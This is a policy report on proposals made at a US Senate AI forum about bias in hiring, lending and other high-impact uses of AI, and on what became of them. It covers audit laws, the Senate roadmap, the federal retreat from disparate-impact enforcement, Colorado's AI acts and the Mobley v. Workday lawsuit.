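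Doshi (2023) described Google's existing practices and proposed no compulsory audits or regulator. Hundreds of employees had tried to make Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, break company policy. After tests of this kind, Google restricted Bard's use of "I" so that people would be less likely to mistake it for a person. Nearly all the tests concerned generative AI, which most of the other guests were not complaining about. Google also had a programme that rewarded outsiders for finding faults, and its guidelines set out which faults were "in scope".

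### Disclosure and outside scrutiny

Stoyanovich wanted Congress to require government and industry to tell people when AI is involved in a decision about them, what the system is meant to do and how it was tested. After serving on a New York City task force on automated decisions, she concluded that an independent body must enforce disclosure. The city had been promising openness about its own systems since 2017 but had disclosed few of them.

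She also gave an example of useless disclosure. New York uses lottery numbers to help match children with middle schools, and after public pressure it began giving parents their child's number, but in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that few parents can read. Her son's number began with "a5", which put him at about the 65th percentile, and she thought the city should have told parents the percentile.

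Stoyanovich's most unusual proposal was a "high-impact AI tax", modelled on a carbon tax, to pay for research, education and regulation. She pointed out that the safety fund Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had just announced, at a little over $10 million, was negligible compared with the companies' valuations. A carbon tax is charged on each tonne of carbon dioxide, but she did not say what the AI tax would be charged on. She also argued that most AI systems are high-impact, in which case the tax would fall on most of the industry, whether or not the systems were harmful.

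Mattu (2023) trusted official enforcement less. As a journalist, he had used ordinary browser tools to watch how websites handled visitors' data, and his team found that a third of top hospitals' sites were sending patient data to Facebook. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, was supposed to prevent this, but nobody had been checking. He proposed an "inspectability API", a standard connection through which people could export their own data from a product and give it to researchers or journalists. Outsiders could then investigate a company without being invited. The API would be less useful for a hiring or lending model, because researchers can learn little from one person's file until they have collected many others, including those of people who were accepted. Mattu acknowledged that applying the idea to AI needed more research.

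### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City already required one kind of audit. Local Law 144, in force since July 5, 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

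The central measure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%), the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold in federal guidelines. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.3, and keep using the tool, though someone might sue under other discrimination laws.

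Many tools score people instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias. In an invented example, five men score 90 and five score 40, while five women score 60 and five score 50. The median is 55, half of each group is above it, and the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But an employer that interviews everyone who scored at least 80 will see five men and no women.

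Stoyanovich called the law "a good first step" but criticised it for not requiring employers to tell rejected applicants why the tool screened them out, or requiring anyone to show that the tool works. The second omission is more serious, because a personality test whose results change with the résumé's file format could still score men and women equally. The required audit also covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so it would miss a tool that systematically rejected older or disabled people, one of the harms she warned about. Some auditors also think calculating bias figures isn't enough. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), from a team that had published audits under the law, treats a review of the employer's governance and risks as a precondition for a sound bias test.

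Few employers published audits or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of nineteen audits in the first six months. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that description, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, doesn't use such a tool or is ignoring the law.

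In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. It also reports that the department had received two complaints in two years, and that staff correctly routed three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's helpline.

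A city of more than eight million people produced only two complaints, more likely because applicants didn't know about the software than because they were content. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, which often left applicants unaware of the software. A law that relies on complaints will therefore catch few of the employers that disclose the least.

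The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews, but it's too early to know whether employers have changed their behaviour. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

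### Explaining a refusal

Borrowers already have a right to the explanation that Stoyanovich wanted for job applicants. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice that gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. Narayanan cited these notices as a model that other fields had neglected.

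Girouard told the senators that complex models can meet this standard. Upstart uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each input moved a score. They come from a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In an invented model with two inputs, debts and time in the current job, a typical applicant scores 70 and Maria scores 50. Giving the typical applicant Maria's debts lowers the score to 60, giving them her short job history instead lowers it to 66, and making both changes lowers it to 50. Her debts therefore lower the score by 10 points if they are added first and by 16 if they are added second. SHAP takes the average, 13. The same calculation gives 7 points for job history, and the two values add up to the full 20-point difference.

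Maria's notice would list debts first. Girouard described Upstart's explanations as "simple to understand and actionable", but following this one might not get her the loan. If the lender requires a score of 68, reducing her debts to the typical level would raise her score only to 66. SHAP values describe how the model reached a score, but an applicant can't read directly from them what change would be enough. They also depend on which applicants count as typical, and when two inputs contain similar information, SHAP can split the effect between them so that neither looks important.

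The explanations also don't show that the model is fair or accurate. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, deliberately built racist classifiers for which SHAP could produce innocent-looking explanations. There is no sign that Upstart has done anything like this, but a regulator would be unwise to accept the explanations as proof that a model doesn't discriminate.

O'Neil, more sceptical than Girouard, wrote that even a prediction from a simple linear regression is hard to explain, let alone one from sophisticated AI, and preferred to measure how a system treats people. Narayanan called the idea that AI is an unexplainable black box a "myth", partly because many predictive tools are simple and partly because outsiders can learn how a system was built and how it behaves without looking inside. He and O'Neil are close on that last point. But statistics about how the lender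 treats thousands of other people won't tell Maria why it refused her.

### Who should make the rules

Narayanan opposed creating a new AI agency because existing regulators know their industries and can fit rules to them. Upstart's history partly supports this. Girouard, its chief executive, said the founders walked into the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's San Francisco office in 2012, before launching the company, and then worked with its staff weekly and sometimes daily. Congress passed no new law on AI lending, and Girouard thought the 1970s credit statute applied reasonably well. He still expected other fields to need new regulation, and asked for simple, universal rules and clear jurisdiction. Girouard was describing his own company's regulator, but he is unusual among chief executives in crediting heavy regulation with helping the business.

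Lending may be a poor guide to other uses of AI, because few fields have such an old and specific law or a regulator that examines companies' models. Police facial recognition has neither. Narayanan's proposed procurement rules could cover it, since police departments buy the software, but only if the cities and states that pay for it adopted the rules.

Harrison wanted Congress to give agencies broader authority, with clear powers to make and enforce rules, and to give people effective legal redress. She also recommended that the United States explore the European Union's approach, then still under negotiation, which would require systems used for important social and economic decisions to meet standards for data quality, accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination. Makers would also have to keep records and provide for human oversight. Under the law that the EU adopted in 2024, makers of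 most high-risk systems for hiring and credit assess their own compliance, which Narayanan would consider inadequate.

Rice asked for a comprehensive statute built around civil rights. Under it, developers would review a system for bias throughout its life, test it for discrimination and fix what they found. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would examine how well federal agencies oversee AI bias. She offered her organisation's auditing framework as one tool. She also proposed public access to key data, an idea that deserves more attention than it got. Economists can debate racial gaps in mortgage pricing because federal law makes lenders disclose data on individual loans, but no comparable public dataset exists for hiring. Rice also wanted federal money for civil rights and consumer groups, which lack the means to examine these systems. Mitchell had a similar hope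 for the forums. She told Miller that "corporations are good at protecting themselves" and that people were the ones who needed the government's help.

The technology industry's trade association wanted Congress to move more cautiously. Oxman (2023) argued that lawmakers should first look for gaps in existing law, including Title VII, and then regulate particular uses of AI instead of whole technologies or sectors. But he defined high-impact uses fairly broadly, to include decisions that could cause harm or materially affect someone's access to goods and services, and other serious risks to civil rights. That definition would cover most of the lending, housing and hiring tools that worried Rice and Harrison.

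Oxman also wanted the law to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the deployer that decides how to use it. The developer would document what the model can and can't do, and the deployer would assess the risks of its own use. He had general-purpose foundation models in mind, but the Optum case is a good test of the idea. Hospitals blamed Optum for the racial bias, and Optum implied that the hospitals were responsible. Under Oxman's proposal, Optum would have had to make clear that the tool predicted spending, and the hospitals would have had to consider whether spending was a sensible measure of who needed care. Neither could then simply blame the other. But a hospital can check for bias only if it has the data and staff, and according to Narayanan, the hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model did not challenge its claimed accuracy.

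## What became of the proposals?

In May 2024 the forum's four hosts, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a nonbinding roadmap for AI legislation. They wrote that the nine forums helped inform it, but they did not attribute any recommendation to a particular guest.

### The Senate AI roadmap

The senators began the chapter on high-impact uses by saying that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI, which few at the fourth forum would have disputed. They wrote that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where the law requires a clear understanding of how it works. They asked Senate committees to look for gaps in the law and, if necessary, to draft "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI". This is close to what Oxman had requested for the technology industry.

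| Proposal at the forum | Treatment in the roadmap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing law against AI systems | Endorsed, with access for regulators to the information they need | Adopted |
| Test the AI that government buys | Endorsed, with faster purchasing of systems that pass | Adopted |
| Independent audits and minimum performance standards | Committees should support auditing standards and work out when to require tests before release | Softened |
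| Tell people when AI is involved in a decision | Committees should consider a law on disclosure, including best practices | Softened |
| Explain decisions | Committees should explore "if and when" this is necessary | Softened |
| Divide responsibility between developers and deployers | Committees should consider whether new liability standards are needed | Softened |
| Give people a way to challenge a decision | Nothing specific | Absent |
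| Public inventories of government systems, an AI tax, an "inspectability API" | Nothing | Absent |

The senators also supported a comprehensive privacy law, which Mattu had said the country lacked. They were much more timid about discrimination, acknowledging that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact". That was an odd way to describe the forum's subject, given that Schumer had closed the forum by concluding that unchecked bias does real harm.

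Another weakness of the passage on audits is that its chapter recommends regulating AI by capability, but most of the systems discussed at the forum were not very capable. Optum's tool did damage by predicting the wrong thing, and a regulator looking for powerful models would have ignored it. Requiring the "accurate and representative data" that the senators repeatedly requested wouldn't have prevented the damage either, because the tool's spending data were accurate.

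The recommendations do not mention facial recognition, which took up much of the forum. The closest item is a request that committees review whether some uses of AI should be "extremely limited or banned".

The senators were more definite about money. They wanted federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. (The Associated Press reported this as $32 billion over three years, but the roadmap's text has the annual figure.)

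The four senators left the legislation to committees partly because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". They also faced political obstacles: any AI bill would be hard to pass in an election year with a divided Congress, and the four told the Associated Press that they had sometimes disagreed but thought consensus was imperative (Jalonick, 2024, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*). The first bills to move were about elections, and a Senate committee voted on three of them the day the roadmap came out.

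### Praise and criticism

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected more than twenty responses to the roadmap. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, commended the roadmap and offered to help carry it out. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called it "a strong start" and was glad that it did not propose a single federal agency for AI. Narayanan had also opposed such an agency, but he wanted existing regulators to do much more than the roadmap proposed.

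Civil rights groups were mostly unhappy with the roadmap. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law compared it to a treadmill, with "lots of energy expended, but little forward movement". Cody Venzke of the ACLU wanted a law that would require notice, audits and human alternatives, and the withdrawal of systems whose harms can't be fixed. Spencer Overton, a law professor, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had attended the first forum, was milder, calling it "a first small step".

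Researchers also objected to the process. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, wrote that the forums "functioned as a stalling tactic". The nine forums took place in one autumn, but the whole process took the senators almost a year, and Congress might have drafted a bill in that time. Still, there is little reason to think that a divided Congress would have passed one without the forums, and several critics' demands, such as mandatory audits, were the least likely to get Republican votes. Janet Haven of the Data & Society Research Institute complained, more convincingly, that there was already enough evidence to design protections, and that the senators had produced suggestions for Congress to "consider" or "explore".

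### Two presidents and a bill

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days before the forum, led to firmer rules than anything in the roadmap, but mainly for the government's own systems. Guidance from the Office of Management and Budget in March 2024 required federal agencies to test AI that affected people's rights, look for discrimination, notify people and offer them a human review. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

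The budget office's replacement guidance, issued in April 2025, uses the term "high-impact AI" and still requires testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring and a way to appeal, although agencies can waive these requirements. It no longer includes the specific duties to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination. Nothing indicates that either version of the guidance came from the forum.

The bill closest to what Rice and Stoyanovich wanted is the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Markey introduced in September 2024. It would ban algorithms that discriminate, including by disparate impact, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Developers and deployers would have to get independent evaluations before and after release, and individuals could sue. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, reintroduced it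 in December 2025. It will lapse again unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the rule that a neutral practice can be illegal because of its unjustified effects. He also told them to review their regulations and pending cases. Agencies had few other legal tools against a model that discriminates through proxies without anyone intending it.

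The effect is probably greatest in lending. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to state in its credit regulation that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. That regulation was the main support for applying the doctrine to credit. Without that support, a lender has much less legal reason to look for an equally good model with a smaller approval gap, as Relman Colfax wanted Upstart to do.

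Housing has more protection because a 2015 Supreme Court decision still lets tenants and home buyers sue over disparate impact, although the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to delete its own disparate-impact rule and leave the matter to judges. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rule against disparate impact by organisations it funds, which include many police departments.

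The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In an opinion published on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department accused the commission of violating civil rights law through old guidelines that pressed employers to consider race, as reported in CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*.

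According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the department's lawyers argued that liability based on effects alone works as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate", because an employer can protect itself only by watching its racial numbers. They would limit disparate impact to practices that suggest a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". An employer would need only a rational reason for a practice. Applicants would have to prove that the practice caused the gap, and then offer an alternative that served the employer equally well.

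Under the department's test, the employer in the earlier commuting example would no longer have to show that commuting distance is a business necessity. It could say that people who live nearby tend to stay longer, and that would probably be enough.

The department's worry has some basis. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, then threw out the results because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted. The city said it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters sued instead, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them.

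But an employer or developer can often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race. Researchers studying Optum's tool removed most of its bias by changing what it predicted. The legal argument is also weaker than the policy one, since Congress put "business necessity" into Title VII in 1991, and a practice that is merely rational or convenient is not necessary. Courts do not have to follow the department's opinion. Civil rights advocates fear that the opinion will make discrimination harder to prove (Hill, 2026, *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*). This seems likely with AI, because a model that has learned a proxy for race may leave no evidence of anyone's intent.

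In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race, sex and job category. The commission considers the data unnecessary for enforcement and not worth the burden on employers, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, said that collecting the data "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination". *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that former Democratic commissioners replied that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination.

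These reports cover people who got jobs but not those who were turned away, so they would never have been enough to audit a hiring tool. Investigators can still use them to decide which employers to look at. Rice had asked for more public data of this kind, but the proposal would reduce it.

On October 28, 2026, the EEOC also withdrew its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records, a common input to automated background checks. It has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths threshold. Workers can still sue employers under Title VII, but they would have to do so without the agency's help.

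### Colorado's two laws

Colorado came closest to enacting the forum's proposals. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in "consequential decisions" on matters such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Deployers also had to assess their systems' impact, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct their data and appeal those decisions.

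None of this took effect. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and on May 14, 2026, the state repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, due to start on January 1, 2027, keeps notices, explanations, correction of data and human review, but drops the duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. The title of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is fair as far as individual rights go, but the new law does retreat from making companies look for bias before it hurts people, as O'Neil and Rice wanted.

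The law's strength will depend on rules that the state's attorney general was still drafting in October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, and for a narrower presumption about when a system has "material influence" on a decision (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The presumption matters because New York City's hiring law shows the risk of letting employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer and children's organisations asked for stronger rules.

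The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Businesses complain that the promise isn't binding. This focus could also leave most victims of algorithmic bias waiting for enforcement, since the bias is seldom intentional.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but apply only to businesses covered by California's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

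### Can Washington stop the states?

Technology companies and the Trump administration argue that differing state laws will slow AI development, and they want federal law to override, or preempt, many of them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. In the order, he cited Colorado's 2024 act as an example, arguing that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could force models to give false answers. The act required reasonable care, though his argument might hold for a rule that required equal results for every group. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so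 the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Congress does not seem to have passed one.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 Colorado act in April 2026, and Mills reports that enforcement is suspended. The suspension makes little difference for now, because the old act never took effect and the new one hasn't yet. The attorney general's enforcement plans suggest that Colorado expects to apply the new law in January.

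The case for a single national standard is weaker because no such standard exists. Preempting state laws without a federal law on high-impact AI would leave people with the existing civil rights statutes, just as agencies are cutting back enforcement of those statutes.

### Mobley v. Workday

Private lawsuits don't depend on those agencies. The most important one began in February 2023, months before the forum, when Derek Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers that used its software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at those companies, often within minutes of applying.

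Workday argued that it could not be liable because it does not hire anyone for its customers. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, held that a software company can be an employer's "agent" under discrimination law if the employer gives it the job of rejecting applicants. The EEOC, then under Democratic control, had filed a brief supporting Mobley. The ruling decided only whether the claim could proceed, so Mobley still has to prove that Workday's software rejected applicants on employers' behalf.

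Lin has since let the case grow. In May 2025 she allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. On June 22, 2026, she ruled that Workday could face claims under California law from applicants outside the state, because it allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability to proceed, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That answers a charge of disparate treatment, but software that treats employment gaps as relevant to job qualifications can still screen out people who have been ill.

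On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings. Workday says that employers make the decisions, that each chooses which features to turn on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. These are serious objections. Court papers mention about 1.1 billion applications rejected through Workday's software, but that figure doesn't show how many of them its AI scored. An employer can reject people within minutes using a simple rule, such as a question about work permits.

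Workday also points out that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most job applications end that way. The relevant question is whether older applicants fared worse where the features were on, and nobody has answered it because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age. New York City's compulsory audits don't cover age either.

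Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, rejected applicants could still sue individually, but each would have to find out whether the software had scored them and pay an expert to show that it discriminated.
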